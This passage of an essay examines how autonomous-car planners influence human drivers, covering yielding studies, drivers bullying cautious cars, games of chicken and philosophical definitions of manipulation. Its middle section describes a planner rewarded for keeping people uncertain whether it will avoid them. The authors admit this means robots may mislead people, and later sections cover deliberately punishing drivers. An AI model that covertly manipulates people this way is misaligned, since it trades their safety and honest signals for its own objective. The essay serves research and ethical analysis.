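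Age differences also appear when people cross a road. In *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, older adults' odds of accepting a gap of any given size were 0.45 times those of children (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.96). Their odds were 0.58 times those of younger adults, but this difference was not statistically significant. Older adults also distinguished less between gap sizes than younger adults did, taking more of the small gaps and fewer of the large ones. A planner that relied only on older people's average caution would therefore misjudge their response to short gaps.

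The evidence on driving experience is mostly indirect. In a survey of 99 people reported in *Driver Monitoring for a Driver-Centered Design and Assessment*, those who had been driving longer found merging less stressful. Nervous beginners may well yield readily, but others are overconfident. Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* that some young drivers underestimate risks and overestimate their own ability, and that it is unclear whether age or inexperience matters more.

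How much people stand to lose in a collision depends on how they are traveling. Suppose a driver and a cyclist are equally selfish, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that an approaching car won't stop. If a collision would mean a loss of 20 for the driver and 200 for the cyclist, insisting on going first carries an average loss of 1 for the driver and 10 for the cyclist. If yielding means a loss of 2 for either of them, the driver insists and the cyclist yields. A planner that assumed they had the same amount to lose would wrongly attribute the cyclist's yielding to generosity instead of fear.

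### Estimates that leave people room

Supporters of these methods can reply that telling drivers apart also protects people. Sadigh's planner stayed put when the driver behind seemed distracted, which it could not have done if it treated all drivers alike. In the traffic that was three-quarters cautious, distinguishing between drivers prevented merges that would have failed one time in five. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that grades driving styles and avoids areas where its predictions could be wrong. In simulation, its car had no collisions among conservative, moderate or aggressive drivers.

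A car can also use type estimates to help another driver. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* simulates a car that opens a gap for the driver behind after estimating how much space she likes. The car estimated about 48 metres when it probed and about 109 when it only watched, while the average on a real American motorway at that speed was 42. With the better estimate from probing, the car could make a smaller gap, and the surrounding traffic braked and accelerated 38% less.

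This reply is strongest for people who visibly cannot react, and weaker for those who have adapted to slow reactions by leaving more room, as the older drivers in Yan and colleagues' study may have done. A planner can classify their large gaps as willingness to yield. Suppose one in ten of the drivers who look cautious is slow to react and makes room in time with probability 0.80, while the rest do so with probability 0.99. The average is still about 0.97, so the car merges ahead of all of them, even though the slow drivers fail to make room in time in one merge out of five.

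Designers could let the car's estimate of a driver's type make it more careful but never less. The car would merge only if it would have merged without knowing the driver's type, and even then it would hold back if the driver seemed unlikely to yield. In evenly mixed traffic, it would go back to waiting for everyone. In traffic where three-quarters of drivers were cautious, it would merge ahead of the cautious drivers and wait for the bold ones, so the cautious drivers would still do all the braking.

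## How people respond to a pushing car, at first and after many encounters

In the merge example, each driver had a fixed probability of yielding, which the planner had to estimate. Real drivers may not respond to a pushing car as the response model predicts, and their responses may change after twenty encounters with the same car. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in driving simulators.

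### Slowing down or speeding up on approach

In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) studied drivers turning left across the path of an oncoming automated car that had the right of way. Nineteen people aged 22 to 28 sat at a steering wheel in front of a screen and waited at a junction behind a lorry. When the lorry pulled away, they saw the automated car 80 metres off, with nobody in its front seats. At its starting speed, it would arrive in about 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. Each person decided 200 times whether to turn before or after it.

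In some trials the car held a steady speed. In others it braked for one second and then accelerated back to its original speed, or accelerated for one second and then braked. In still others it braked or accelerated for two seconds and kept the new speed. The table shows how each manoeuvre changed the car's arrival time, calculated from the speeds, and the odds that the driver turned first.

| What the car did | Change in its arrival time | Odds of the driver going first, relative to a steady car |
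|---|---|---|
| Braked briefly | about 0.25 s later | 1.65 |
| Accelerated briefly | about 0.25 s earlier | 0.88 (not statistically significant) |
| Braked for two seconds | 2.6 to 5.3 s later | 4.48 |
| Accelerated for two seconds | 1.0 to 1.5 s earlier | 0.46 |

The brief acceleration may still have had a modest effect, because the data are compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds to a 15% increase.

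Drivers' odds of going first were about six times higher when the car started one second further away. The brief braking affected their odds as much as about 0.27 seconds of extra gap would have, close to the quarter of a second it really added. So on average, the braking did not mislead drivers about how much time they had. A driver who judged the car at the wrong moment could still have made a mistake. At its slowest, the faster of the two cars looked 4.3 seconds away, but it was about to speed up and arrive in 3.5 seconds.

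Drivers responded to the two-second acceleration as if it had shortened their time to turn by less than half a second, when it had actually shortened it by at least a full second. A car that speeds up to claim its priority therefore seems to deter fewer people than it should, and those who still turn probably have less time than they think. The half-second figure is a rough estimate because there were only two starting times, and the car was also slower when drivers had more time.

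Part of the explanation may be that people had nearly made up their minds before the car did anything. Zgonnikov and colleagues modelled each decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for going or for waiting. In the best-fitting version, people started about two-thirds of the way from neutral to "go", possibly because the instructions told them to turn left in each of these trials. People who went usually decided in about 0.6 seconds, a full second faster than people who waited. The car that accelerated only briefly and the one that kept accelerating moved identically for the first 1.25 seconds, so any difference between their effects must come from drivers who had not yet decided by then.

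Participants could press a button whenever they found the car's behaviour confusing, weird or unintuitive. They pressed it mostly when the car braked for two seconds and they had waited anyway, and slightly more often when it braked briefly than when it kept a steady speed. Zgonnikov and colleagues stop short of recommending the brief braking, because the car signals that it will yield and then immediately claims priority.

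The effect did not appear in overtaking. For *In the driver's mind*, Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024) asked 30 drivers to pull out from behind a slow car on a rural road while another car approached from 240 or 280 metres away. In some trials the oncoming car braked for two seconds and then regained its speed, which gave the driver 10 or 20 metres more room. Across 3,438 decisions, the braking had no detectable effect on whether people overtook. It also made no detectable difference whether they believed the oncoming car was automated or driven by the experimenter from a dummy simulator beside them. A change of speed may be harder to see at 240 metres than at 80. Whatever the reason, a response model fitted to left turns would overestimate how much a car can influence someone who is overtaking.

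### A car that never gives way

People respond much more consistently to a car that keeps going. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) analysed an experiment in which 50 drivers in virtual-reality headsets met automated cars at a four-way junction with yield signs. The car matched the driver's speed on the approach so that both would arrive at about the same time. One version always yielded, another never did, and a third responded to the driver by imitating how human drivers had behaved towards one another at a junction.

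The never-yielding car crossed first in 185 of 195 trials. It crossed first in 70 of 74 trials when the human had the right of way, almost as often as when the car had it (68 of 71). The responsive car crossed first in 23 of 75 trials when the human had the right of way and in 41 of 75 when the car did. Even the always-yielding car crossed first in 48 of 199 trials, because it stopped only until the way was clear and some drivers waited.

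People gave way to the car that never yielded about 95% of the time, which is above the 0.92 threshold in the merge example. A planner that learned from such encounters, using that example's penalties and no term for right of way, would go first regardless of who had priority.

Drivers did not always brake to give way. Broaddus and colleagues fitted a simple model to the drivers' use of the pedals. In one layout where the human had priority, the model predicts that drivers accelerate as the never-yielding car passes, because it will soon be out of the way, but brake when either of the other versions goes first. A decisive car can therefore take someone's turn and still make that person brake less than a hesitant one would.

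People may have resented waiting, since the only alternative was a simulated crash. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that the drivers in this experiment had better experiences with the responsive car than with the versions that always or never yielded. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) found that drivers prefer an automated car to drive aggressively when it has the right of way, and defensively when the driver has priority or priority is unclear. This suggests that people mind an assertive car less when it is only taking its own turn.

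People can react differently to the same car, as virtual-reality merging trials by Scarì and colleagues show. Each of the 20 drivers did 40 merges, half of them against the retuned 2016 planner. When participants joined from the slip road, they merged ahead less often if the car on the main road was automated (p = 0.024). Of the 13 who noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently, seven said they became more cautious, for instance by keeping a larger distance, while five said they took the initiative by speeding up or overtaking. One of the five said they overtook cars whose colour led them to expect dangerous behaviour, so that the cars' changes of speed no longer affected them.

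A response model that predicts the average reaction would underestimate the caution of the seven and overestimate that of the five, who are the ones likely to accelerate into the gap. The drivers learned to recognise the automated cars by their paint alone, and robotaxis are easier to spot because they have roof sensors and company markings.

### Yielding that fades

If people can learn to recognise a pushing car, they can also learn to deal with it. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had the same people meet the same car 36 times, 12 times each on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The car treated every encounter as a new leader-follower game.

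Forty-five people online watched an animation of how each encounter began, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores, so that improving skill would not distort the results.

Participants earned points for making progress along the road and lost 100 for a collision. The car lost only 10 for a collision and was otherwise rewarded only for slowing the person down, not for getting anywhere itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how long influence lasts than about how an ordinary merge would go. The low collision penalty also favours pushing. In the merge example, the car gains 4 by going first whether or not the driver yields, but loses C if the driver doesn't, so it goes when (1 − p) × C is less than 4. This requires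 a chance of yielding above 60% when C is 10, and above 96% when C is 100.

Online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = −5.80, p < 0.001). The increase was significant on the motorway and at the junction but not at the roundabout (p = 0.25), where people had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The ten drivers also got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first (t(29) = −5.95, p < 0.001), and this improvement was significant in all three settings.

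The two groups seem to have learned different things. A follow-up paper, *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), describes the online participants as learning to ignore the car and the drivers as learning to anticipate and avoid it. Avoiding the car makes a collision less likely, whereas ignoring it only works if the car backs off. Ignoring it resembles the way some people bully cautious cars, except that here the car pushed first.

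The online experiment had no comparison group that met a courteous car, and people in simulators tend to speed up anyway. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports that drivers on average went faster and followed more closely over four simulated drives, which it describes as consistent with familiarisation. Growing skill with the pedals cannot explain the change in the online experiment, where participants only chose from a menu, but they could have become more willing to risk points.

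If drivers yield less often as they get used to a car that pushes in, a planner that doesn't update its model of their responses becomes a safety problem. Suppose drivers yield with probability 0.97 when the car first appears in a city and 0.85 once they are used to it. In the merge example, pushing in would go from an average gain of 2.5 to an average loss of 3.5, but a planner that still predicted 0.97 would keep merging.

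### A reward for keeping people unsure

In their 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues reasoned that the car lost its influence because people learned to predict it. They proposed three ways to make it harder to predict. One adds random noise to its movements, within limits meant to rule out collisions. Another rewards it for ending up in positions it has not been in before. Their third proposal concerns what people believe about the robot, and works as follows:

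1. The designers divide the robot's reward into a task, such as slowing the person down, and a coordination part, such as avoiding collisions.
2. The planner assumes that the person is unsure about the coordination part. Let b be the probability, in her eyes, that the robot is trying to avoid collisions.
3. For each action the robot might take, the planner predicts how b will change. It rises if the robot acts like one that avoids collisions, and falls if it doesn't.
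4. The planner measures how unsure this would leave her, using entropy. With only two possibilities, the entropy is H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b). This is 1 when b is 0.5 and approaches 0 as she becomes certain either way.
5. The planner adds λ × H(b) to the robot's ordinary reward, where λ is a weight set by the designers, and chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a car will avoid hitting her. If the car backs off now, it earns an ordinary reward of 3 and she becomes 95% sure. If it presses on, it earns 2.8 and she becomes only 60% sure. Without the entropy term, the car backs off. The entropy term adds λ times her uncertainty, which would be 0.29 if the car backs off and 0.97 if it presses on. With a λ of 0.5, the totals are 3.14 for backing off and 3.29 for pressing on, so the car presses on, giving up some of its ordinary reward to keep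 her uncertain.

The entropy term rewards the car for keeping the driver unsure whether it will avoid her, not for seeming dangerous. If she were 90% sure that it would not avoid her, the same term would favour reassuring behaviour. The car still loses points for a collision, but its influence over her depends on her being unable to rule one out.

Roboticists usually try to make a robot's intentions easy to read. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that they propose the opposite, and write that robots may "mislead" people to maintain influence. This leaves open whether planned unpredictability counts as manipulation. In their simulations, the entropy term slowed all five kinds of driver more than the original planner or the added noise did.

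They then tested it on people, using a drone. Eleven participants, ten of them men, walked back and forth across a room fetching blocks for a tower while the drone crossed their path. Each person met the original leader-follower drone 25 times and the one with the entropy term 25 times. Both drones were rewarded for crossing quickly and penalised for collisions. The original always backed away once the person came within a fixed distance. The drone with the entropy term switched at random between backing away early and waiting until the person was closer.

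The original drone spent significantly more time in reverse (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), which Sagheb and colleagues take as evidence that the unpredictable drone had more influence. But time in reverse depends on the drone's rule as well as the person. A drone that sometimes waits longer before backing away may spend less time in reverse even if people treat both drones the same way. The evidence that the original drone's influence faded is also weak. It reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

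### Planning for people who adapt

The 2025 paper treats the entropy term as a shortcut to a more general planner. This planner tracks a person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and the rules by which it changes. It cannot observe either directly, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates them after each encounter. It chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one.

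Sagheb and colleagues first tested the new planner on a simulated driver who begins by responding to the car. If the car merges in front of the driver in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts to act first and expects the car to respond. After a crash, the driver goes back to responding. Over 100 encounters, the original leader-follower planner, which did not account for these changes, had more collisions than the new planner and slowed the driver less. The test favours the new planner, which was built to handle this kind of change. It still illustrates how a car can crash more because it keeps relying on a driver's habit that its own pushing has changed.

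In the human test, 20 college-age participants each drove 180 trials, 60 with the original planner, 60 with the same planner plus added noise, and 60 with the new planner. Half of the trials with each planner were on a motorway and half at a junction. The car had the same reward as in the 2022 experiment, so it again gained by slowing people down. The new planner did not include the entropy term, so the experiment did not retest deliberately keeping people unsure.

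In both settings, people made less progress against the new planner than against either of the others (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The new planner also had fewer collisions than the other two at the junction (p < 0.001), but about as many collisions as the noisy planner on the motorway (p = 0.87). Sagheb and colleagues suggest that drivers had clearer expectations about who should go first at the junction, whereas on the motorway they could keep weaving between lanes to get past.

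Participants also rated the cars on a seven-point scale. They found the new planner harder to predict than the original (p < 0.05) or the noisy version (p < 0.001), and felt they had to change their own driving more. Adding random noise was evidently not enough to stop people from working out what the car would do. The junction results also show that a car can be less predictable and still have fewer collisions, at least when the people around it respond by holding back, which slows their progress and takes extra effort.

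The results for progress and collisions are probably less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis appears to treat the 600 trials with each planner in each setting as independent, although each of the 20 people drove 30 of them. The tests on the ratings are based on 20 people, so this problem affects them less.

A planner that detects that people have stopped yielding could lower its estimate of the probability of yielding and wait for a bigger gap, instead of trying to regain its influence. This would have done little to help the planner in this study, because its objective was to slow the person down. A car designed only to reach its exit could use the same knowledge about how people adapt to stop interfering with them.

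### Students, points and real streets

Most participants in these experiments were young. The average age was about 25 for the ten drivers in the 2022 study, 22 in the drone study and 24 in the 2025 driving study. Sixteen of the 20 people in the 2025 study had played racing games. The experiments included few older drivers, who turned more conservatively in Yan and colleagues' simulator, so nobody knows whether they would also learn to stand up to a pushing car. If only bold drivers learn to do so, cautious drivers will do a growing share of the braking.

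In the automated-truck study, stable differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variation in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions and the order of the drives together accounted for 2–10%. Because people differ this much, an average over ten or twenty students may depend heavily on which students signed up.

A driver who crashes in a simulator loses points and moves on to the next trial. Someone who would risk 100 points to find out whether a car will stop may not risk an injury, so yielding could fade more slowly on real roads. Real encounters are also further apart and more varied. But a company can run the same software in thousands of cars, so what a driver learns from one of them may apply to all the others. Reddy argues in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* that simulator studies of how drivers adapt are useful only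 if they study long-term change, and a few dozen encounters in quick succession hardly do that.

Some evidence comes from real roads, though not from studies of especially pushy cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field studies in which people felt more comfortable following automated cars and left shorter gaps behind them. In one of these studies, aggressive and moderate drivers behaved more aggressively around automated cars, but the remaining drivers did not. This fits the worry that cautious people will keep yielding while others learn not to. The paper's own data came from a single source, so it could not compare how people adapt to automated cars with different driving styles.

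Robotaxi companies could make that comparison with their own records by counting how often people yield to the same manoeuvre on the same streets in the first month of service and again a year later. They should also keep a separate count for drivers the software classes as cautious, because the overall average could stay the same even if those drivers yielded more and everyone else yielded less.

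## When people take advantage of cautious cars

In the experiments on repeated encounters, some drivers learned to resist a car that pushed them to yield. People can also learn that a cautious car will always yield, which is the basis of the best argument for assertive driving.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and whoever swerves first loses. Traffic produces milder versions whenever two people want the same stretch of road at the same time. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people play chicken online for points worth two cents each. Applied to a pedestrian and a car, with the pedestrian's points first, their payoffs look like this:

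| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **Pedestrian goes** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best by going while the other yields, but if both go, both get nothing. With these payoffs, the pedestrian should go if she thinks the car is more than 40% likely to yield. A real crash is much worse than getting nothing. If she lost 10,000 points in one, she would have to be 99.7% sure that the car would yield. She can't be that sure a stranger will yield, since he may be drunk or looking at a phone, but she might be that sure of a self-driving car that she knows will stop for anything in its path.

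The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that in conflicts like this, the side that can credibly commit to going first wins. A driver who throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This works only if the other driver sees it happen, and if both drivers do it, they crash. By the same logic, if a company lets everyone know its cars will always stop, other road users can always go first.

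Leader-follower planners model the car as committing to an action and the person as responding to it. But a person who knows that the car will brake whenever she holds her course can commit to going first and make the car respond to her.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies game theory to crosswalks. The model suggests that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of automated cars with impunity because the cars are risk-averse by design. In a related blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, the model also implies that the cars' disadvantage at crosswalks could slow their adoption, and that automated cars could help bring about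 neighbourhoods designed around walking.

That last prediction makes it harder to call the pedestrians bullies. At many crosswalks they already have priority, and they wait only because they can't trust human drivers to yield. Someone who steps out there because the car will stop is using their right of way. The complaint about bullying fits people who step out when the car has priority, or who stand in front of it for fun.

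*Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a survey of 493 people in Australia, who said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones. However, the survey measured only what people intended to do, and they may be less willing to take the risk on a real road.

### A small chance of not stopping

Roboticists use the term "freezing robot" for a machine that can't make progress through a crowd. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) propose a solution based on sequential chicken, a model they and others introduced in 2018.

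The model divides the paths of a pedestrian and a vehicle into squares leading to the point where they cross. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to slow down and advance one square or keep going and advance two. Slowing down loses time, but if neither slows down, they crash, which is far worse for both. Working backwards from the final squares, where the result is known, gives the best choice at every earlier position. When the two are equally placed, each should yield with a probability that starts low and rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them yields, the other goes first.

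This leaves a very small chance that neither yields, which gives the pedestrian a reason to yield. Suppose stepping out saves her five seconds, and being hit would be as bad for her as losing a million seconds. A one in 200,000 chance that the car won't stop is then enough to cancel the benefit. But if a million people a day stepped out anyway, the cars would hit five of them.

Camara and Fox consider it unethical to program a car to provoke crashes, and they warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They add that the model also works with milder penalties, as long as the car imposes them more often. Ideas under debate include horns and jets of water, but the option they explore is driving close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable. If the discomfort is as bad for her as losing ten seconds, the car would have to inflict it half the time to cancel a five-second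 gain. They acknowledge that the legal status of even these milder penalties is unclear.

Camara and Fox report that when a crash would be worse for one side, that side yields more often. They suggest that this can make it rational for people in a hurry to buy a heavy SUV, at least until everyone else has one too. It also means that a threat meant to deter pushy pedestrians would deter frail people more than fit ones, regardless of who had been taking advantage of the car.

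In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model on a real vehicle for the first time. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a one-person vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. They had to take small steps, which slowed them in roughly the same proportion as the vehicle, and a passenger could cut the vehicle's power at any time.

People became more likely to yield as they approached the vehicle, which matches the model's prediction. They won 57% of the contested situations, but the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close, so the figure doesn't show who would win on a street. The model fitted best when a crash was treated as no worse than losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were confident the passenger would intervene, or were reacting more to the vehicle's closeness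 than to the danger of being hit. The passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

### Whether people exploit cooperative machines

In the chicken game from the table, 69% of participants yielded to a human partner and 56% to an AI (p = 0.025). Karpus and colleagues found a much larger gap in a trust game. A player who had been trusted could either share the points, giving each player 70, or take 100 and leave the other with nothing. When the other player was human, 75% of people shared, but only 34% did when it was an AI. Participants had expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human. In a third game, people also felt less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than a kind human.

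Chicken resembles traffic more closely than the trust game does, but its result is less certain. When the researchers repeated both games with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game, but more of them yielded in chicken. The researchers attribute the increase in yielding partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious during the pandemic.

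Exploitation also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game in Japan. There, 66% of people shared with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Japanese participants who did exploit an AI felt guiltier about it than Americans had.

The AI in these games lost nothing when people exploited it, but a robotaxi may be carrying a passenger who is late for work. In one version of the 2021 experiments, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. The experiments did not test whether people would hold back for the sake of a particular person.

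Experiments with drivers are smaller, and their results conflict. Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, had 17 people drive a simulator through junctions with stop signs. The traffic left one usable gap, and anyone who took it would force the next car to brake. The researchers told participants that the automated cars drove defensively, although all the cars behaved the same way. When participants could earn a bonus for finishing on time, they took the gap 89.0% of the time in front of an automated car and 69.4% in front of a human driver. Without a time limit, the figures were 27.1% and 34.1%. Time pressure seems to have mattered more than the type of car, but it also made drivers more willing to pull out in front of an automated car than a human-driven one.

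The same group did not find this in a follow-up study, *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022). Its 13 participants each made 100 left turns under time pressure and left similar safety margins in front of both kinds of car. TRL, a British transport research organisation, also reported no significant difference in a simulator trial, although people did pull into smaller gaps when the traffic contained more automated cars. The cars' driving style may matter too. In *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) found that drivers needed larger gaps in front of recognisable automated cars when those cars were aggressive than when they were defensive, which supports the idea that people are more likely to push in front of cars known to be cautious.

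In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for the same effect in recordings of real American traffic. They compared 706 times a driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 times a driver cut in ahead of another human. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human drivers, and the difference persisted among cars travelling at similar speeds.

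The recordings don't show why people cut in. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. The drivers cutting in also tended to drive faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was probably growing in most cases. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that automated cars may simply leave more room for people to move into. Some drivers may be taking advantage of the cars, while others have correctly judged that they brake reliably.

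### A car that punishes bullying

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a car could discourage people from taking its turn. Their online game had a one-lane bridge with a human player at one end and an automated car at the other. Whoever started closer had the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

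For 18 participants, the car was always cautious. If it had the right of way but the participant drove onto the bridge anyway, it backed off. For the other 37, the car behaved the same way until a participant bullied it, and then punished that participant in the next round. If the participant behaved fairly in that round, the car went back to cooperating.

The researchers designed the punishment to cost the car as little as possible. In the notation of the earlier leader-follower game, leaving out x, the car chooses

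the u that maximises R_car(u, d(u)), subject to R_driver(u, d(u)) ≤ θ

where θ is a cap on what the person can earn. With a cap of two cents, the car's best plan was to drive onto the bridge, block it for 18 seconds and then finish crossing. It also sounded its horn throughout, because people had not understood the punishment without it.

Roughly 15% of participants never bullied the car. All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did so more than once, but 14 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car stopped after the first time (p = 0.0016). In a survey afterwards, 73% of those who had played with the punishing car called their own driving fair, compared with 32% of the others.

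The experiment shows that people will bully a car that always backs down, and that a penalty much milder than a crash can change their behaviour. It is less clear how much of the change was due to the lost money and how much to the horn. Despite both, 17 of the 31 bullied the car again. Participants also had only a few cents at stake and could not get hurt. On a real road, a car that blocked a bridge for 18 seconds would delay everyone else in the queue.

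### Holding a turn and taking one

The evidence gives designers good reason to make cars that go when they have priority and yield when they don't, rather than cars that always yield. In the payoff table, if the car has priority and the pedestrian knows it will go, she gets 20 points for yielding and none for going. If she has priority and knows the car will yield, she gets 100 for going and 70 for yielding. Neither she nor the car gains anything by breaking the rule. If each has priority half the time, both average 60 points. If they ignore priority and each yields at random 40% of the time, which is the game's equilibrium, they average 40 points and crash in 36% of encounters.

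A car that holds its turn can't prevent exploitation entirely, because it still has to stop for someone who steps out regardless. But it doesn't need to threaten anyone to do better than a car that always yields. In the virtual-reality junction study, Broaddus and colleagues report that when the self-driving car had the right of way, human drivers went first in 54 of 75 trials with the always-yielding version and in 34 of 75 with the version that imitated human drivers. In some of those 54 trials, the driver was probably accepting a turn the car offered rather than bullying it. The never-yielding version almost never lost its turn, but it also took nearly all of the human drivers' turns.

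None of this justifies taking priority from someone who has it. A car can defend its turn by committing to go first, but commitment also works for a driver with no right to go first. In the bridge game, Cooper and colleagues calculated that without the cap on the person's earnings, the car's best strategy was always to cross first, even when the human had the right of way.

Motorway merging is a harder case, because a car on the slip road doesn't have priority but may need help to get in. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 experiments, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that automated cars will create their own traffic jams if nobody lets them join. That is a reason for the car to indicate early, match the traffic's speed and take its turn where merging rules give it one. But a driver who holds her speed isn't bullying the car, because it had no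 right to the space in front of her. If people are less willing to do favours for machines, a response model trained on merges between humans will overestimate how often drivers make room for a car they recognise as automated.

Cars also shouldn't drive more aggressively toward everyone because some people bully them. The car in the bridge game punished the same person who had just bullied it, but on a street the next driver is usually a stranger. If one driver in five takes advantage of the car, and it retaliates against whoever it meets next, four out of five of the people it punishes will have done nothing wrong. A company could try to recognise repeat offenders, but it would have to keep records on the people its cars meet. Driving more aggressively toward everyone would be even less fair, because it would mostly burden cautious drivers, who are the least likely to have taken advantage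 of the car.

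## Whether provoking a driver by motion is manipulation

In the engineers' sense, a car manipulates a driver whenever it plans its movements to affect hers, whether it is defending its own turn or taking someone else's. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most of their definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

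### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The clearest case of bypassing reason would be a subliminal advert that worked, so that people bought a drink without considering whether they wanted one. Few real tactics are like this. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, is still thinking about what to do. But a definition of manipulation that covered every non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about texting at the wheel. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by the damage it does to a person's reasoning. In Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, and use people's own reasoning to do it.

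On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or a fixation on the wrong detail. Iago does all of this to Othello. The account does not easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which can work on people who see exactly what is going on.

The pressure account fits those cases better. The manipulator attaches a penalty to refusal, like a doctor who lets a patient know that turning down a drug will cause bad feeling. If the penalty is severe enough, the pressure becomes coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver draw the line where it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to refuse.

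Noggle has since proposed that manipulative trickery and manipulative pressure both work by getting people to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty state of mind. In pressure, it is acting against one's better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone just to end a teenager's nagging. A driver who brakes for a car that has cut in makes neither mistake, because she sees the car correctly and braking is the best thing she can do.

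Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, including both biases that most people share and that person's particular fears. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Deception is one way to manipulate someone, since it plants a false belief.

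Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that guilt trips are a problem for this account too, because people can know that someone is manipulating them. Susser and colleagues reply that an obvious guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. Once people notice an influence, they can take it into account like anything else.

Roboticists sometimes ask whose interests a robot's influence serves. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, define manipulation as exploiting the way people think or feel in order to steer them, mainly for the benefit of the system or its designers. A car that backs up slightly so that a waiting driver will go first seems acceptable by this standard, because it benefits that driver. But nearly every merge serves the car's own passengers, so asking who benefits can't separate polite merges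 from manipulative ones. The difference depends on whether the car exploits the way the other driver thinks or feels.

### Four tests for a machine

Most of these definitions assume a human manipulator. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* how to recognise manipulation by a system whose designers never intended it. They describe four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

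A system has an incentive to influence people if changing what they do can raise the reward it receives in training. An influence-aware planner has this incentive because a driver who brakes makes the merge quicker and safer for the car. The incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it.

As Carroll and colleagues use the word, a system has intent only if its behaviour makes sense as the result of something like planning, in which the system works out how that behaviour will affect its objective. They say this makes no claim about machine minds. One test they discuss, from Hal Ashton's work on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

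These conditions are hard to check in a language model, because nobody can look up what the system predicts or values, but a leader-follower planner has both written into it. By this test, the car in the slip-road merge intended the woman to brake. It could have waited, it measures the hatchback's speed, its response model predicted the braking, and the braking improved the planner's score for merging.

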